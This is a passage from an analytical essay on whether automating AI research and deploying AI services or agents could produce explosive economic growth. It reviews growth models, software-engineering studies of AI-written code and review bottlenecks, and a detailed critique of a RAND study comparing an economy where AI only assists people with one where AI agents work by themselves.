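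Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model several research sectors in which progress in one can speed up progress in others. For example, better software can speed up research into chips, and better chips can run more software. The model also includes an economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of feedback together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

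In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, growth becomes infinite within six years if software research is fully automated and other sectors are 5 percent automated. Bottlenecks don't change this result if automation advances fast enough. The 5 percent figure is surprisingly low, but full automation of software research is a very demanding assumption. The simulation is better evidence that a small amount of automation in other sectors can strengthen a fast feedback loop in software research than it is for any particular date.

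The formulas above help explain why the economic loop matters so much. Suppose machines do all research, and the elasticity between tasks is one in both research and production. If higher output then pays for more machines, growth becomes explosive when capital's exponent in production exceeds 1 minus the ratio b/(1 − p). The exponent is about 0.3 today, and it would have to exceed 0.67 with Bloom and colleagues' ratio but only 0.4 with Ekerdt and Wu's. Aghion and colleagues interpret the exponent as the share of production tasks that machines do, so a moderate amount of further automation in ordinary production could be enough to make growth explosive, though not if the elasticity is below one.

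Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives the software loop about a 50 percent chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, the chip technology loop about 65 percent, and the chip production loop about 80 percent. These figures are judgements, but their order is plausible. Producing more chips mostly requires building more factories of a known design, so it depends less on finding new ideas. It also depends far more on construction, electricity and equipment, so this loop would probably be the slowest to start.

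Data may limit all three. Trammell and Korinek point out that some knowledge comes only from economic activity, such as how a product fails in use. If research needs this knowledge and little else can replace it, even a million virtual researchers would eventually have to wait for the economy to generate more.

Much faster research could also weaken the incentive to invest in it. An inventor earns a profit only until someone invents something better, and that period may shrink to a few months. Aghion and colleagues describe a case with two stages of innovation in which AI speeds up only one. Investment in the other stage becomes less rewarding, and overall growth can fall. If this happened, governments could pay for research that firms no longer find profitable.

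Nobody has settled how strong the combined loops are. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* was written to help forecast whether AI capabilities will accelerate, according to two of its nine co-authors in a METR (2026) research note. The paper lists future work on its model with economic feedback, including estimating the condition for self-sustaining acceleration and extending the model to separate research sectors for software, hardware and data.

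### What AI developers measure

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues note in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they plan to use their models to develop the next ones. Both companies have published figures on how much they already do this.

According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article about Anthropic's report on its own engineering, Claude writes 80 percent of the company's code, up from less than 5 percent before the preview release of its coding agent, Claude Code. Code output per person had risen eightfold by 2026. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes a chart in which the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. At $600 a day, a researcher would spend $150,000 in a year of 250 working days. Willison guesses that the steep rise from late July began when staff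 gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

These figures show heavy use, but f can't be calculated from them. If writing code made up a hypothetical 30 percent of research work and AI services did 80 percent of it, f would be 24 percent. Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much progress, because some of it may be code that nobody would have bothered to write before. The spending figures don't measure what the companies get in return.

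Tests of actual improvements show more modest results. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human competitors made training 33 times faster over 82 improvements. METR estimated that each further speed-up of 1 percent took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500, and that most of this time went into ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a record from March 2026. By the same estimate, $10,000 would pay people for a speed-up of about 4 percent. The AI agents made only small contributions. METR calls its estimate of the human cost very uncertain, and newer models may do better.

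Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, suggest how AI agents can be used heavily but contribute little. They compare an agent that helps to optimise an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. Several researchers have observed that agents so far pick only the low-hanging fruit. A robot could pick most of the apples on a tree and still save the farmer less than half of the work, because the remaining apples need a ladder.

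Agents now do most of this automated work. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its staff used to copy short pieces of code from chatbots into a text editor, but moved in 2025 and 2026 to coding agents that write and edit code themselves, sometimes whole files. Drexler expected AI research to produce agents without needing them, but agents now help do the research too. Many of them may still count as services, because their jobs are bounded. The evidence therefore fits research by bounded agents much better than research by services that never choose their own steps.

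### Narrow systems in the laboratory

AlphaFold, a narrow system that predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks, is the best-known AI success outside AI research. Its developers received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. The prize is good evidence that a system with no agency can solve an important scientific problem, but we can infer little from it about economic growth, which depends on what biologists and drug companies can do with the predictions.

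Studies of firms give some indirect evidence. Babina and colleagues (2024), whom Trammell and Korinek cite, found that AI contributes to firms' growth mainly by speeding up product innovation. But their study covers business uses of AI in general, so we can't tell from it how much a scientific predictor adds. The growth was concentrated among larger firms, which may have had more laboratories, data and staff to develop whatever AI suggested.

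A narrow predictor can greatly speed up research by choosing what to test. Suppose chemists have a million possible compounds, one in a thousand works, and their laboratory can test 100 a year. If they choose at random, they find a working compound about once every ten years. If a service ranks the compounds so well that one in 20 of its top choices works, they find five a year, or 50 times as many, without more laboratory capacity. A perfect service would raise this to 100 a year, and the chemists could then find more only by running more tests.

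Agrawal, McHale and Oettl have modelled this kind of search, in which researchers look for useful combinations of existing knowledge. According to Ruan's summary of their results in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), better prediction can speed up discovery, but discovery still depends on testing hypotheses and on the capacity to run experiments. Trammell and Korinek draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same line of work. Ideas may be getting harder to find partly because a human brain can't consider many ideas at once. Larger AI models might have less of this difficulty, which would raise p.

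Drug development shows how later stages can limit the gain. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a company spends 40 percent of its budget on finding and refining compounds and 60 percent on clinical trials, that trials take eight years, and that one in ten compounds tested succeeds. If AI services made the discovery work free and instantaneous, the company could afford 1.7 times as many trials and would eventually produce 1.7 times as many drugs, but the first extra drug would still take eight years to reach patients.

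An open-ended agent would have to wait for the same trials. It might plan them better or recruit patients faster, but it couldn't make a chronic disease develop more quickly.

Predicting which compounds will succeed in trials would be worth much more than designing them faster. If two in ten succeeded instead of one, trials would produce twice as many drugs on average, and if discovery work were also free, the company's output would rise 3.3-fold. This prediction is a narrow, well-defined task, but a service would need to learn from data on how drugs affect patients, and much of that data comes from trials.

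## The cost of joining, checking and supervising services

Most of what services produce needs some kind of check before anyone can rely on it, though few checks are as slow and expensive as a clinical trial. Someone also has to say what the services should make, pass information between them, and pay if the result fails. This work is part of the cost of production, like electricity and computing power. If it still takes a lot of human time once the services are nearly free, it will limit growth.

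### Where the time goes

The bracket job at the packaging plant involves five kinds of coordination. The manager has to specify what the bracket must do. The design service has to get the history of the crack, which the manager described to a different service. The engineer has to catch errors in the designs. If a design fails its test, somebody has to decide whether to change the alloy, the shape or the budget. And if the bracket breaks and injures a technician, someone has to be liable.

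Services can help with all of this except the liability, since a service has no money of its own to pay damages. An agent that did the whole job would avoid some of the handovers, which is one reason firms may prefer agents.

*The Orchestration Gap* (2026) offers a simple formula for what a firm can save on coordination:

yearly saving = runs per year × coordination cost per run × share of that cost that automation removes

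Suppose a plant spends $10 on coordination for each of the 20,000 invoices it handles a year, and $30,000 for each of its two yearly production line redesigns. Halving these costs would save $100,000 a year on invoices but only $30,000 on redesigns, although the redesigns are far more complicated. The paper notes that coordination costs are often measured, but how much of them automation removes at each stage rarely is.

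### When people still spend a tenth of the time

Suppose a job takes ten hours, and services take over everything except specifying and checking, which take one hour. A worker can then finish at most ten jobs in the time that one used to take, even if the services are free and instantaneous. In general, output per worker can rise at most by a factor of 1 divided by the share of human time that remains.

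| Human time left per job | Output per worker, at most | Growth per year if spread over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 3.5% |
| 25% | 4 times | 7% |
| 10% | 10 times | 12% |
| 1% | 100 times | 26% |
| 0.5% | 200 times | 30% |

A 40-hour job could keep about 12 hours of human work and still allow 6 percent growth for 20 years. Explosive growth over the same period would leave only about 12 minutes. Supervision is therefore a much bigger obstacle to explosive growth than to rapid growth.

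Supervision differs from other bottleneck tasks, such as rewiring old buildings, because automation creates more of it. If brackets become so cheap that the plant orders five times as many, the engineer has five times as many designs to check. As with other bottlenecks, growth lasts only while human time per job keeps falling.

### Small errors in a long chain

If a job passes through 20 services that each succeed 99 percent of the time, and failures are independent, the whole job succeeds about 82 percent of the time without checks (0.99^20). If each service succeeds 95 percent of the time, that falls to about 36 percent.

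In what economists call O-ring production, the qualities of the steps multiply to give the quality of the result, so improving one step makes every other step more valuable. Michael Kremer introduced the idea in 1993 and named it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026) add in *O-Ring Automation* that automating one task gives a worker more time for the others. In an invented example, a worker does three tasks at a quality of 0.9 each, which multiply to a result of 0.73. A service takes over one task at a quality of 0.85, and the worker uses the extra time to raise the other two to 0.95. The result improves to 0.77, even though the service is worse than the worker at its task. Automating one task therefore changes the gain from automating the next, and Gans and Goldfarb find that firms may have to automate several tasks together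 to profit. Workers' income can rise under partial automation because their remaining tasks matter more.

How much supervision a chain needs depends on where people check it. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model work as a sequence of steps. When AI performs several neighbouring steps in a row, a person checks only the last result, and the AI repeats the whole chain until the result is right. The expected human time is

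time for one check ÷ (success rate of step 1 × success rate of step 2 × ...)

The next table applies this formula to the job with 20 services and gives the average number of human checks per finished job.

| When a person checks | Services succeed 80% of the time | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every service | 25 | 21 | 20 |
| After every fifth service | 12 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| Only at the end | 87 | 2.8 | 1.2 |

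People save time by checking the work of unreliable services fairly often, but once services are reliable, it is faster to check only at the end, which leaves little more than one check per job. Making the services even more reliable then saves almost no time. Any further saving has to come from quicker checks or from accepting some jobs without checking each one.

The formula assumes that a check takes the same time regardless of the number of earlier steps. This is plausible for a program that either runs or crashes, but less so for a bracket drawing that looks fine but is based on the wrong load. The formula also assumes that repeating the chain costs nothing and does no harm, so it doesn't suit a chain that sends payments. If services built on one model all fail on the same 5 percent of jobs, the chain succeeds 95 percent of the time instead of 36 percent, but repeating a failed job doesn't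 help.

The model also implies that AI should sometimes do steps that people do better. In one example, AI gets a middle step right only 30 percent of the time but handles the steps before and after it well. Having a person do the middle step would split the chain in two. Giving all three steps to AI takes the least human time, 15.6 units, compared with 35.4 when each step is assigned to a person or AI based on which would take less human time for that step alone.

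The order of steps matters for the same reason. In another example, a job has two steps that suit AI and two that don't. If they alternate, the firm does best by using no AI. If the suitable steps are next to each other, AI does both and the job takes about 13 percent less human time. A count of the tasks that AI could do may therefore overstate how many it will do.

Demirer, Horton and colleagues studied records of how people use the AI system Claude and found patterns that fit the model. AI did consecutive steps far more often than expected by chance, and it was more likely to do a given kind of step when it also did the adjacent steps. For most occupations, though, the researchers had to use a language model to determine the order of the tasks. They got similar results for business processes in which practitioners had written down the order of the steps.

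A chain of this kind doesn't require agency, because the order of the steps can be fixed in advance. But someone has to know the order, and jobs that take a different path each time need a coordinator that can choose the path.

### Cheap execution and scarce verification

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect verification to become the main limit on growth. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly, because verification takes human time and experience. More and more work therefore becomes cheap to automate but too expensive to check. They point out that the first popular AI products generated chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds.

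They also expect the supply of good checkers to shrink. People usually learn to judge work by doing simpler versions of it, and AI is taking over much of that junior work. Experts are also turning their knowledge into training data for systems that may replace them.

Firms may not wait for checkers, since skipping a check can be profitable. Suppose a service makes a serious mistake in one job in 1,000, each mistake causes $50,000 of damage, and a $30 check catches 90 percent of mistakes. The check prevents an average of $45 of damage per job, so it is worth doing. But if the firm pays for only half of the damage, the $30 check saves it only $22.50, so the firm skips it. Catalini and colleagues argue that this gap between private and social costs will lead firms to use too many unverified systems, and they want liability rules that make firms bear the full risk.

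By the same calculation, skipping checks is reasonable when serious mistakes are rare enough. If the service made a serious mistake in only one job in 10,000, each check would prevent an average of $4.50 of damage and would no longer be worth $30 to anyone. An insurer with reliable figures on how often the service fails could cover the risk for about $5 a job plus its own costs.

Catalini and colleagues focus on systems with broad agency rather than ones that follow narrow instructions, but much of their argument also applies to bounded services. Human attention is just as limited, courts still need someone to hold responsible, and junior workers lose practice whichever kind of system replaces them.

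Checking a narrow service's work should often be easier than checking an agent's, though. To check an agent that spent a month running a supply chain, someone may have to reconstruct why it took hundreds of actions. A service that reads invoices returns one result for each, which a person can compare with the invoice. It also does the same task thousands of times, so people can check a sample. If an auditor inspects 300 invoices chosen at random from 10,000 and finds no mistakes, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 percent, with 3 percent of the effort of checking everything. People can learn much less from a sample of an agent's work if its jobs are all different.

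But the result of a bounded task can be hard to judge, because limits on what a service does while it works don't guarantee a quick way to test its answer. A service that predicts metal fatigue, for example, has a clear input, a clear output and a fixed budget, yet nobody may discover a mistake until a part breaks years later.

Using AI to check AI can save human time, but Catalini and colleagues warn that shared blind spots can create false confidence. Suppose each service in the chain of 20 succeeds 95 percent of the time, an automatic checker inspects each result, and a service tries again whenever the checker finds an error. If the checkers catch 90 percent of errors and never reject good work, the job succeeds 90 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent without checkers. If shared blind spots mean that they catch only half of the errors, it succeeds 59 percent of the time. Automatic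 checks help in both cases, but a firm that expected the higher success rate and got the lower one would have about four times as many failures as it expected.

### How software teams coped

Software development provides the best field evidence because it leaves detailed records at each stage. Developers save their changes in batches called commits. They propose adding a set of changes to a program through a pull request, which colleagues can review, and later package the program as a release for users.

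*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compares each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracts the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

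The company reached its target in the tenth month. The researchers' main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output about 1.5-fold, with an initial jump of about 12 percent and further gains with use. Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold because the company also had more active developers, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
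| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

So the company merged more code, but people examined a smaller share of it. The table implies that the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose about 1.7-fold, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. If the company had required comments on 39 percent of pull requests, and reviewers had commented on no more pull requests than they did, it could have handled about 1.7 times as many as before instead of 3.1 times.

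Less human review caused no obvious fall in quality. Developers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures would miss faults that take months to appear. He and colleagues also could not measure how much the extra code was worth. The company didn't assign AI tools at random, and other ways of estimating their effect give increases from 14 to 42 percent. It also did not limit spending on the tools, so most firms would probably gain less.

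It is less clear whether reviewing AI-written code takes longer. He and colleagues found that pull requests with AI-written code took about 20 percent longer from the first human review to merging, with no extra rounds of revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8 percent more rounds. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than humans' did, although four of the five agents drew more comments. Developers may give agents easier tasks, which would make the agents look faster. Many projects may also barely review agents' work. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61 percent of agent-written pull requests in popular projects, though someone may have read them without commenting.

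In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced AI's effect through to finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table gives the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
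|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Together, all three generations of tools, including autonomous agents, increased commits by 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent. The study also covered four app marketplaces, where new apps became more common but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. The extra apps may be of poor quality, or users may need longer to find them.

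Demirer, Musolff and Yang explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous one with further work, such as reviewing and testing. The figures for autocomplete fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for that work. With their parameters, unlimited free code would raise releases by only about 9 percent if people did no more work at the later stages. They call this exercise suggestive, and the limit would be higher if developers moved their time to those stages.

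Their data come from public projects and provide little evidence about business software or quality. The developers also chose when to adopt the tools, perhaps just as they were becoming busier. Adopting Docker, a tool without AI, came with a lasting 23 percent increase in commits, so part of the measured effect may not be due to AI. But this bias would have to be much stronger for commits than for releases to explain the whole difference.

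Neither study isolates non-agentic services. The study by He and colleagues examined the use of Cursor and Claude Code, which both include agents. In the study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, autocomplete comes closest to a non-agentic service, but it only assists the developer. Agents raised releases more than autocomplete did, and in the study's model this is because they help with later stages such as preparing pull requests. A narrow service that only tested or reviewed code might therefore raise output more than a better service for writing it.

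### Supervision outside the fast loop

Drexler distinguishes taking part in work from guiding or monitoring it. Guidance and monitoring need not grow with the number of jobs, which suggests a way around the tenfold limit. Suppose the plant's managers spend 200 hours a year supervising its purchasing services as a whole. That is 72 seconds per purchase at 10,000 purchases a year, and about seven seconds at 100,000. AI can also help with supervision, for example by comparing rival plans or flagging the few purchases that look unusual.

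Replacing whole processes, as Drexler expects firms to do, would also remove coordination. A plant that printed its own brackets from tested designs would no longer need anyone to compare suppliers, approve orders or chase deliveries.

The software company moved in this direction late in the study, when it began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. It reversed more changes than before, but not a larger share of them. This mildly supports Drexler's view, though the study is too short to show whether hidden faults are accumulating.

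A better test would randomly assign similar changes to full human review or to automatic review with human spot checks, and count serious faults for at least a year. Researchers could also plant known errors in the work and compare how many a checker catches when it shares a model with the system it checks and when it doesn't. For the economic claim, the most useful figure would be the human hours spent on each finished product that customers use, including time spent on repairs and complaints. Drexler's view would gain a lot of support if that figure kept falling at firms that had rebuilt whole processes around services, while their failure rates and insurance costs stayed level.

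## RAND's comparison of a tool economy with an agent economy

Most growth models have no variable for agency, and the software studies can't separate the effects of agents from those of services. The study that Sytsma published at RAND in October 2025 comes closest to estimating the difference. It compares Tool World, where AI only assists people, with Agent World, where AI systems work by themselves and firms can copy them. On average, GDP in Agent World is about 3.6 times as large as in Tool World by 2045. No AI system in Tool World ever replaces a worker, so the gap is closer to the GDP lost by keeping a person in every task than to the GDP lost by doing without agents.

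### The two economies in equations

Both economies start in 2025 with the same output, capital, population and technology. Output in Tool World is

Y = K^0.35 × (A × people)^0.65

and in Agent World it is

Y = K^0.35 × (A × (people + ω × AI workers))^0.65

Here A is technology, which in this version multiplies labour instead of total output, and ω is how many people's work one AI worker does. The equation adds AI labour to human labour, which makes AI workers perfect substitutes for people. If ω is 3, an AI worker does the work of three people, however many AI workers there already are.

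Tool World has no AI term at all, so a tool that helps an accountant or a welder adds nothing directly to output. AI can help only by speeding up research, which follows a version of the ideas production function:

yearly change in A = λ × R × A^φ

R is research effort, and Sytsma sets the constant λ so that productivity initially grows by 0.9 percent a year. In Tool World, AI multiplies each human researcher's output by between 1.1 and 1.9. In Agent World, AI researchers join the human ones, and each counts as between one and 20 human researchers. Human researchers are 0.5 percent of the population in 2025, and that share grows by 1.8 percent a year in both worlds.

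AI workers come from computing equipment:

AI workers = χ × computing equipment

The economy spends a fixed share of GDP on the equipment, whose price falls by 15 percent a year. After a takeoff date between 2026 and 2030, χ, the number of AI workers per unit of equipment, also rises as computing gets cheaper. By 2045, this feedback multiplies χ by between 1.4 and 26. Sytsma calls the feedback self-replication, but he explains it as firms running more copies when copies are cheap, which they could also do with a translation service.

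He ran 1,000 simulations from 2025 to 2045, each with a different combination of values for the uncertain quantities. He also graded the evidence for each value.

| Quantity | Value or range | Evidence, in Sytsma's grading |
|---|---|---|
| Saving | 20–30% of GDP | Strong |
| φ, the effect of existing knowledge on research | 0.45 | Moderate |
| Extra research output from AI tools | 10–90% | Limited |
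| Spending on computing equipment | 0.3–10% of GDP | Limited |
| Work of one AI worker (ω) | 1–10 people | Highly speculative |
| Output of one AI researcher | 1–20 people | Highly speculative |
| AI workers per unit of computing (χ) | 0.00001–0.01 | Highly speculative |
| Strength of the replication feedback | 0.1–1.0 | Pure speculation |

The upper limit of ten people per AI worker assumes that an AI can work around the clock, about four times a normal working week, at roughly twice a person's speed. Spending 0.3 percent of GDP on computing is close to the current level, while 10 percent would resemble a wartime mobilisation.

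### Average and typical results

| | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean GDP in 2045, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World grows faster than Tool World by 3.8 percentage points a year on average, and by 2.6 points in the median run. A few extreme runs raise the averages a lot, because in some of them Agent World ends up several orders of magnitude richer than Tool World. At the median growth rates of 4.6 and 2.0 percent, Agent World would be about 1.65 times as large as Tool World after 20 years, which is a better guide to a typical run than the ratio of 3.6. Both median rates are below the 6 percent mark for rapid growth.

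Tool World finishes ahead in about 2 percent of runs, by an average of 0.1 points a year. Sytsma attributes this to inefficient agents and scarce computing. Another cause is that his research equation for Agent World leaves out the boost from AI tools, even though he writes that researchers use them in both worlds, and a real economy with agents would presumably keep them. Agent World therefore does less research than Tool World when there are few agents.

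He also notes that Tool World's extra 0.2 points of growth are close to Acemoglu's estimate. The agreement is probably a coincidence, because Acemoglu counted savings on production tasks but not gains from research, and the Tool World figure does the opposite. An economy with assistive AI could have both gains.

### What drives the gap

To find out which assumptions matter most, Sytsma trained a statistical model to predict the growth gap from the values used in each run, then shuffled the values of one quantity at a time and recorded how much worse the predictions became. The number of AI workers per unit of computing, χ, mattered most. Spending on computing equipment and the productivity of AI researchers also mattered a good deal. The size of the gap depends mainly on quantities for which there is little or no evidence.

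Growth is faster in simulations with more agents. On average, 1 percent more agents goes with a growth gap that is 0.03 points wider, so doubling their number would widen it by about two points. Many runs end with millions or billions of AI workers. Sytsma acknowledges that the model has no explicit limit on electricity, although he cites an estimate that data centres worldwide could need 327 gigawatts by 2030, nearly four times as much as in 2022.

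The range for χ doesn't fit the calculation behind it. One unit of computing is a petaFLOP-day, which is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations. Sytsma assumes that an AI worker needs 10^15 operations a second, his estimate for the brain, for 5.7 hours a day, or about 2 × 10^19 operations. One unit should therefore support about four AI workers, but the highest value in his range is one worker per 100 units. At that value, an AI worker would need about 400 times as much computing as he estimates for the brain. A higher χ would help Agent World, but it is hard to say by how much because he gives neither the starting stock of equipment nor its price in dollars.

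### The threshold at 90 percent

Sytsma also sorted the results by the share of researchers who are AI. Agent World grows only slightly faster than Tool World when that share is below 25 percent, but its advantage exceeds 30 percentage points a year by 2045 when the share is 90 percent or more. He concludes that partial adoption may bring only a fraction of the benefits, because ideas get harder to find and only a huge AI workforce can make up for this.

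Much of this threshold may come from measuring AI researchers as a share of all researchers. At 10 percent, there is one AI researcher for every nine human researchers. For each human researcher, there is one AI researcher at 50 percent, nine at 90 percent, and 99 at 99 percent. Moving from 50 to 90 percent therefore adds nine times as many AI researchers as moving from 10 to 50 percent. Runs with many AI researchers also tend to have many AI workers in production, who raise output even if research makes no progress.

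His figures for productivity growth support this explanation. In the runs with at least 90 percent AI researchers, productivity growth ends at 1.4 times its initial rate. If the initial rate is 0.9 percent, as in 2025, better technology contributes only about one percentage point to the 30-point advantage, and most of the rest must come from the growing number of AI workers and the capital they help to build. The threshold is weak evidence that an economy must hand nearly all of its research to AI before it benefits much.

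### How much safety would justify forgoing agents

Agents in Sytsma's simulations are safe and do what people want, and he doesn't model any catastrophe. He asks how much extra value Tool World would have to offer, in safety or anything else, for a planner to be indifferent between the two worlds.

The planner adds up output through 2045, discounted at 8 percent a year, and compares the two worlds across all runs. A planner with very little aversion to risk would need 23 percent more output in Tool World to accept it over Agent World, an amount worth 2.8 times 2025 GDP. A highly risk-averse planner would need only 10 percent more, worth 1.2 times GDP, or about $32 trillion. The second figure is lower because much of Agent World's advantage comes from a few runs with very high output, which a risk-averse planner gives less weight.

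These are one-off sums covering 20 years. The lower one is like giving up a tenth of Tool World's output every year. That is expensive, but it could easily be worth paying to avoid a substantial risk of human extinction. Sytsma calls the threshold "relatively modest" and finds this surprising because the model assumes away the problems of agents. If the difference in growth continued after 2045, the price would rise to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP.

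He also estimates that moving takeoff a year earlier is worth about 60 percent of GDP in the median run. But his formula counts all growth after takeoff, including growth that AI didn't cause. By the same formula, an economy that grew by 2 percent a year without AI would gain about 20 percent of GDP, so roughly a third of the median figure may be unrelated to agents.

### Loose ends in the report

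Several numbers differ between the report's text and its tables. Computing equipment loses 10 percent of its value each year in the text, but 15 percent in the table of parameters and the appendix. The lower rate would leave about a sixth more equipment in use by 2045, a small difference compared with the thousandfold range for χ. The text also caps an AI researcher's output at ten times a person's, while the table and appendix allow 20 times. This difference matters more, since the higher cap nearly doubles the average if Sytsma drew values evenly from the range. He probably used 15 percent and 20, because the table and appendix agree on both values and the appendix gives reasons for them.

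He reports the growth advantage at 90 percent AI researchers as 15, 25 and more than 30 points in different places. The gain in Tool World also looks small. Under the printed equations, a tool that raised research output by half should make GDP roughly 6 to 8 percent higher by 2045, but the results table shows 3 percent. This may be partly because he set λ to match 2025 growth, which already included some help from AI.

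The most serious problem is the sign of φ. In the printed equation, a positive φ means that existing knowledge helps researchers make further discoveries, but the text says that it makes discoveries harder. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, gives the standard equation for the growth rate of knowledge:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(−β) × (research effort)^λ

A positive β makes growth harder to sustain in this equation, so Sytsma's text would be right if his φ were this β. He attributes the value of 0.45 to Bloom and colleagues, but that figure isn't in the summary of results in the working-paper version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* The paper's estimates of β include 3.4 for the whole economy and 0.2 for computer chips.

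| How to read the equation | Growth in research effort needed for 1 percent productivity growth |
|---|---|
| As printed, with A^0.45 | 0.55% |
| Standard form, with β = 0.45 | 0.45% |
| As printed but with a minus sign, A^(−0.45) | 1.45% |
| Standard form, with Bloom and colleagues' 3.4 | 3.4% |

Without AI, productivity in the simulations grows by an average of 1.1 percent a year. This fits the printed equation and the standard form with 0.45 slightly better than the version with an added minus sign, which would give about 1.0 percent. Either way, research in Sytsma's model is far more productive in the long run than Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the whole economy implies. Using their value would slow research in both worlds, and Agent World would lose more because its research workforce grows faster. Sytsma reports that changing φ by just 0.01 as AI takes over research can move the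 growth gap by nearly a percentage point.

Sytsma lists broader limits. The two worlds are extremes, and he expects the real economy to fall between them. He models a single economy with no trade or rivalry between countries, in which displaced workers find other work without unemployment or unrest. He thinks these simplifications probably favour agents, but says the true gains could be larger if AI changed how research works or if most of the benefits came after 2045.

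### The missing case: narrow services that replace workers

Sytsma describes the AI in Tool World as a variety of narrow, specialised systems, but in his model they never take over a task. A self-driving taxi, which is narrow but replaces its driver, fits neither world. The two worlds differ in scope and automation as well as agency, so the 3.8-point gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of agency. Sytsma calls the result unsurprising, since he defined Tool World so that human population growth limits its economic growth.

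In a third case, narrow services would do some tasks completely and people would do the rest. The production equation would need an AI term, as in Agent World, but AI could do only some of the tasks. Suppose services can do a share f of equally important tasks, and they supply S units of work, where one unit is the work of one person. As long as S is less than a share f of all work, all S units can be used on the tasks services can do, and people can move to the others. The labour input is then people + S, the same as in Agent World.

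Beyond that point, the tasks that only people can do become bottlenecks. With an elasticity of substitution s between tasks, the labour input becomes

[f × (S/f)^r + (1 − f) × (people/(1 − f))^r]^(1/r), where r = (s − 1)/s

The table shows this labour input as a multiple of the human workforce, with s set to 0.5. It compares single terms in the production equations and doesn't forecast growth.

| Work supplied by AI, compared with people | Tool World | Services for half of tasks | Services for 90% of tasks | Agent World |
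|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 times | 1 | 3.6 | 10 | 10 |
| 99 times | 1 | 4.0 | 55 | 100 |

Limiting AI to narrow services does not reduce output in the first row, even if the services cover only half of the tasks, but it reduces output greatly in the last row, which resembles the extreme runs that pull up Agent World's average. In a typical run, Agent World is only about 1.65 times as large as Tool World by 2045. A labour input of about twice the human workforce would be enough to explain that difference, and services for half of the tasks could supply that much labour. But they would have to cover half of the economy's work, including physical work, and Sytsma's model assumes that agents can do all of the economy's work.

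The research equation would change in the same way. Tool World multiplies research effort by 1.9 at most. With s at 0.5 and plentiful computing, services could match that by automating about 27 percent of research tasks, if researchers moved to the remaining ones. If services automated half of the tasks, research effort could rise fourfold. So if services automated a substantial share of research, growth would be faster than in Tool World, but slower than in Agent World once the remaining human tasks became scarce.

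Supervision would have the opposite effect. If each unit of service work needs v units of human checking, the labor left for other tasks is people − v × S. With services doing nine times as much work as people, checking would occupy 9 percent of the workforce if v were 0.01 and 90 percent if v were 0.1. Agent World has no such term, although agents also need checking.

The equation for AI workers could keep its form, because more computing equipment can run more services just as it can run more agents. The value of χ might rise or fall, depending on whether specialisation saves more computing than coordination uses. χ had the largest effect in the simulations, so services that needed much less computing than agents could put the third case ahead of Agent World for a time, until their limited range of tasks held them back.

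Perfect substitution could continue even if people kept some work. In Restrepo's model, this happens if that work is supplementary, so the kinds of tasks that services cover would matter as well as the number.

Sytsma (2026) has since relaxed the assumption in an appendix to *Decisive Economic Advantage*, which models how an early lead in AI could become permanent economic dominance. The appendix treats human and AI labour as imperfect substitutes, and Sytsma concludes that this needn't prevent dominance. However, the appendix covers only elasticities of substitution above one, where enough AI can always make up for a shortage of people, so it leaves out bottlenecks. The third case needs elasticities below one as well.

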